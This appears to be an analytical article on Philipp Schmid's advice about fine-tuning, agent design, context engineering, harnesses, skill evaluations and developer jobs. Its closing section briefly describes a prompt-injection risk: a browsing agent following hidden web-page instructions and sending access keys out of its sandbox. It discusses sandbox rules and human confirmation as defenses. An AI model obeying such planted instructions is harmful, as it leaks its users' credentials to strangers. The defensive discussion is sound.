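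A company might get 85% of cases right with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 90% if it collected data and fine-tuned Gemma. Schmid said the decision whether to fine-tune changes if a single mistake costs $10,000. Over 1,000 cases, the fine-tuned model would make 50 fewer mistakes and save $500,000. If a mistake costs $1, it would save $50, and the project isn't worth starting.

He thought privacy was the biggest argument for running a model on the user's own device. Data sent to a provider could leak if someone hacked the provider or the user's account, and some fields, such as medicine, restrict where data may go.

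Cost used to be another strong argument for fine-tuning an open model, but he said it had become harder to make. Hosted models were getting cheaper so quickly that a company might not finish fine-tuning its own before the price fell again. He recalled that GPT-4 had cost about $60 per million tokens and that Gemini 2.0 Flash was as intelligent for about 40 cents, a fall of "almost 300x". Those prices amount to a 150-fold fall, but he may have been thinking of input prices, which fell 300-fold, from $30 per million tokens for GPT-4 at launch to 10 cents for 2.0 Flash.

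Either way, he was right about the trend. The two models came out about two years apart, so a 150-fold fall is roughly 12-fold a year. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year.

His own figures also show that a company must use a model heavily before running one itself saves money. He quoted $500 a month for renting a GPU to run the largest Gemma 3. At 40 cents per million tokens, that would buy 1.25 billion tokens from the hosted model. To match that, the rented GPU would have to produce about 480 tokens every second, day and night. Few companies have that much steady work for it, although open models have also become cheaper to run because small ones can now do what only large ones could before.

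Schmid's advice to start with a hosted model suits his employer, because Google sells Gemini by the token. The advice is still reasonable, and it would work equally well with a competitor's model.

He was firmer by December, when he told developers "Don't train your own models (yet)" in *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2025), which draws on lessons from the agent company Manus. If a team spends weeks fine-tuning a model for one set of tools, the next general model may make that work obsolete.

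### Why senior engineers struggle with agents

Schmid's best-known argument about agents is in *Why (Senior) Engineers Struggle to Build AI Agents*, an essay of 26 November 2025. He says junior engineers often build a working agent faster than senior ones, because the seniors don't trust the model and try to control it with code. He compares ordinary programming to directing traffic, where the programmer owns the roads and the lights, and building an agent to giving a driver a destination and accepting that he may take an odd route.

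He describes five habits that cause trouble:

- Engineers reduce what a user wants to yes-or-no values. If an agent proposes a research plan and the user replies that it looks good but should focus on the US market, a program that records only "approved" loses half the answer. Schmid would keep the sentence. A Celsius setting has the same problem with someone who wants Celsius for weather and Fahrenheit for cooking.
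- They fix the course of a conversation in advance. A customer asks to cancel a subscription, the agent offers 50% off, and the customer accepts. A program that labelled the conversation "cancel" at the start is now doing the wrong thing.
- They let an error stop the program. In ordinary software a crash helps people find the bug. But an agent may take five minutes and cost 50 cents, and if step four of five fails, all of that is wasted. Schmid would give the error message to the model and let it try to recover.
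- They write tests that expect one right answer, although there are endless good ways to summarise an email. He would measure how often the agent succeeds, ask another model to grade the quality, and check steps along the way, such as whether the agent searched the company's documents before it answered.
- They design commands for colleagues who already know the system. An agent that sees delete_item(id) can't tell what kind of ID it needs and may invent one. Schmid prefers delete_item_by_uuid, with a description of what happens if the item doesn't exist.

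The last habit fits the essay's title badly, because experienced engineers usually ask for precise names, strict types and documented failures. Here the agent needs more of that discipline. The first habit doesn't require a choice either, because a program can store both "approved" and the user's sentence, as in the write-up of his 2026 talk, which shares the essay's title. A company that may later have to prove that a customer agreed to something will want both.

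Schmid gives no figures for his claim about juniors. According to the write-up, his points come from experience with engineers inside and outside Google. If juniors do finish first, it may be because they skip the hard cases. An agent that handles the cancellation above looks finished in a demo, even if nobody has checked what it does when the customer demands 90% off.

Schmid's conclusion is more cautious than his opening. Under the heading "Trust, but Verify", he writes that agents will fail in many unexpected ways and that trusting one "does not mean letting it run wild". He also says developers need to know when to use a workflow, where the programmer sets the steps in advance, instead of an agent.

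### Is 45 out of 50 good enough?

According to the essay, an agent that succeeds 45 times out of 50, with a quality score of 4.5 out of 5, "can be production-ready".

That is a 90% success rate. If each run is independent, the chance of *k* successes in a row is 0.9 to the power *k*, which is 59% for five runs and 35% for ten. So about two-thirds of people who use the agent ten times will see it fail at least once.

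Fifty runs also don't pin the rate down very well. By the usual 95% standard, 45 successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 79% to 96%:

| True success rate | Five successes in a row | Ten in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 31% | 9% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 96% | 82% | 66% |

The top row is close to an example in *Unit Tests for AI Agent Skills*, by a developer who blogs as mgechev (2026). In that example, the agent nearly always succeeds at least once in five tries, but succeeds all five times only 30% of the time. mgechev calls such an agent flaky and advises reading the record of what it did.

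Real failures are rarely independent. An agent may fail every time on one kind of request and succeed on the rest, so a few customers get all the failures. The average quality score can also hide this. If 45 answers score 5 out of 5 and five score 0, the average is still 4.5.

Whether 90% is enough depends on how much harm a failure does and who notices it. It may be fine for an agent that drafts emails for someone to read first, but it would be terrible for one that issues refunds unsupervised. Schmid did hedge with "can be", and in the 2026 talk he dropped the number. He called an agent that succeeds once in ten tries too flaky to release, and left developers to choose a threshold for their own product.

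### Context and harnesses

In his context engineering essay, Schmid argues that most agent failures are now "context failures" rather than model failures. Context means everything the model receives before it answers: instructions, the conversation so far, saved preferences, documents, and descriptions of the tools it can use.

His example is an email asking whether the user is free for a quick meeting tomorrow. An agent that has only the email replies that tomorrow works and asks for a time. If the same model also has the user's calendar, past emails with the sender and a tool for sending invitations, it can reply that tomorrow is full, suggest Thursday morning and send the invitation.

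Schmid didn't invent the term and credits others for it. In *From Prompt Engineering to Context Engineering*, Layman attributes its rapid spread in mid-2025 to public endorsements from Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

The June essay is mostly about giving the model more context, but by December Schmid was warning about giving it too much. He wrote that most models get worse well before their context is full, often below 256,000 tokens even when the official limit is a million. One remedy is to remove anything the agent can look up again. If the agent has written a 500-line file, the history needs only the file's location. Summarising old messages also saves space but loses detail, so he would do it only when removing things no longer helps. He also recommended giving a model few tools, because one with more than 100 may call the wrong one, and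 Manus shows its model only about 20.

The harness is the software that does this housekeeping. It wraps around the model, runs the tools the model calls and controls what goes into the context. In *The importance of Agent Harness in 2026*, Schmid compares the model to a computer's processor, the context to its working memory, the harness to the operating system and the agent to an application.

He thinks harnesses matter because ordinary benchmarks rarely test a model after its fiftieth or hundredth tool call. Simple arithmetic supports him. If models can't recover from mistakes, one that follows its instructions correctly on 99% of steps completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time, while one that does so on 99.9% of steps completes it 90% of the time. The two would score almost the same on a test of single steps. A harness that catches errors and lets the model try again can close much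 of the gap in completion rates.

Schmid also tells developers to keep the harness small and "Build to Delete", since a better model may soon make clever code unnecessary. Manus rebuilt its harness five times in six months, and Vercel removed 80% of its agent's tools and got faster answers with fewer steps. Both companies were free to rebuild, but a bank that needs approval for every change would find the advice much harder to follow.

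In *The harness is the car*, Dubrov dates Schmid's essay to 5 January 2026, about five weeks before OpenAI published a post on "harness engineering". Schmid was early to write about this topic, though he took much of his evidence from Manus.

### Testing agent skills, and retiring them

Skills, such as the one Google offers for the Interactions API, are one way to supply context. A skill can include scripts and reference documents as well as instructions. The agent always has the skill's name and a short description in its context, and opens the rest when it seems useful.

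In *Practical Guide to Evaluating and Testing Agent Skills*, published on 4 March 2026, Schmid complains that almost nobody tests agent skills. He separates capability skills, which help with something the model can't yet do consistently, from preference skills, which record how a team likes to work. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* makes the same distinction in very similar words. The distinction matters because better models can make a capability skill unnecessary, but no model will learn a team's private habits from general training.

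Schmid's method starts with 10 to 20 prompts, each with its own definition of success. Some prompts should not trigger the skill, because a skill with too broad a description may load for every request. The developer runs each prompt three to five times in a clean workspace, so the agent can't find answers left over from an earlier run. The developer then grades the result rather than the steps the agent took.

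He applied this to the Interactions API skill, using simple text searches to check whether the agent's code used the right library, a current model and the new commands. The pass rate rose from 66.7% to 100%, and rewriting the description alone fixed five of the seven failures. This is decent evidence for his claim about context, since the agent improved when it got better information.

The perfect score is less convincing. Seven failures at a 66.7% pass rate means there were about 21 tests, and an agent that fails one time in ten would pass 21 in a row about 11% of the time. Schmid had also adjusted the skill using those same tests, and a text search can't show that the code runs. Later in 2026, in his talk *Don't Ship Skills Without Evals*, he reported almost 90% on a set of 117 cases. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but the larger set probably gives a better idea of how the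 skill performs.

The talk's write-up also cites SkillsBench, a benchmark that compares agents with and without skills. Across 87 tasks, skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. When models wrote their own skills, all three setups tested did worse than with no skills.

Schmid therefore recommends running the same tests with the skill switched off. If the agent still passes, the developer can delete the skill, which saves tokens and maintenance. In the talk, he advised keeping the tests because a later change might bring the problem back. He also described a Google DeepMind rule that any change to a skill must improve its test results or add new tests.

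His *8 Tips for Writing Agent Skills* (2026) applies the argument about senior engineers to written instructions. He argues that a skill should give the agent a goal and limits, such as never pushing code directly to the main branch. If the exact order of steps matters, the developer should write a script instead.

### Developers' jobs

In the podcast, Schmid disagreed with people who expected AI tools to replace software engineers. He said developers would be needed "for a very long time", then added a much weaker claim, "at least for the next few years".

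Schmid said that software teams were getting smaller, and that the division into front-end engineers, back-end engineers, designers and testers was disappearing because one person with AI could do some of each job. He thought that within a few years, or even months, developers might mostly manage agents and step in when one needed help. He warned that people who refused to use AI would lose out to others who did the same work faster.

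One of his reasons was that the coding tools of 2025 might not properly handle Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code. That reason is now outdated. By April 2026 he assumed in his own tips on skills that an agent could make a change, run the tests and submit the result for review. His other reason, that somebody has to understand the principles well enough to judge what the tools produce, holds up better. A Hacker News commenter made a similar point under his context engineering essay, and another replied that people would eventually never need to look at most AI-written code.

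Schmid said there had never been a better time to start programming. Beginners could ask a model to explain Git, test them on it and answer questions they would be embarrassed to ask a colleague. He advised against pasting in code and asking the model five times to fix it. In his later essays and talks on agents, he discusses how engineers should work but doesn't update his forecast of how long companies will need them.

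### Risk

Schmid has said little about AI risk in the broad sense. In his essays and talks on agents and in the 2025 interview, he takes no position on regulation, catastrophic risk, or whether companies should release the weights of powerful models. He does recommend open models for privacy and control, but as advice to customers. His posts on his Hugging Face profile up to spring 2025 don't cover these subjects either. Neither his silence nor his employer is evidence of what he thinks about them.

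The phrase "responsible AI" appears in his biography on the WeAreDevelopers website, but the organiser wrote that description.

The risks he discusses are practical. Besides privacy and reliability, he talked in the podcast about Veo 3, Google's new video generator. He said there were already many videos online "where you cannot tell what is real and what is not real". He was impressed by the technology, and didn't go on to discuss fraud or propose a safeguard.

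Schmid's clearest safety advice, in the December 2025 essay, concerns agents that can use a web browser or type commands into a computer. He writes that running such an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, "isn't enough". He recommends rules to stop tokens from leaving the sandbox, probably meaning the access keys that let software log in to other services. He also wants the agent to ask a person before it proceeds. An agent whose browser can reach the internet might follow hidden instructions on a web page and send those keys to a stranger, even from inside a sandbox.

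Asking a person to confirm an action works only if they read the request. If an agent asked for confirmation on each of hundreds of tool calls, its user would soon click "yes" every time without reading, so developers have to save confirmations for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions.
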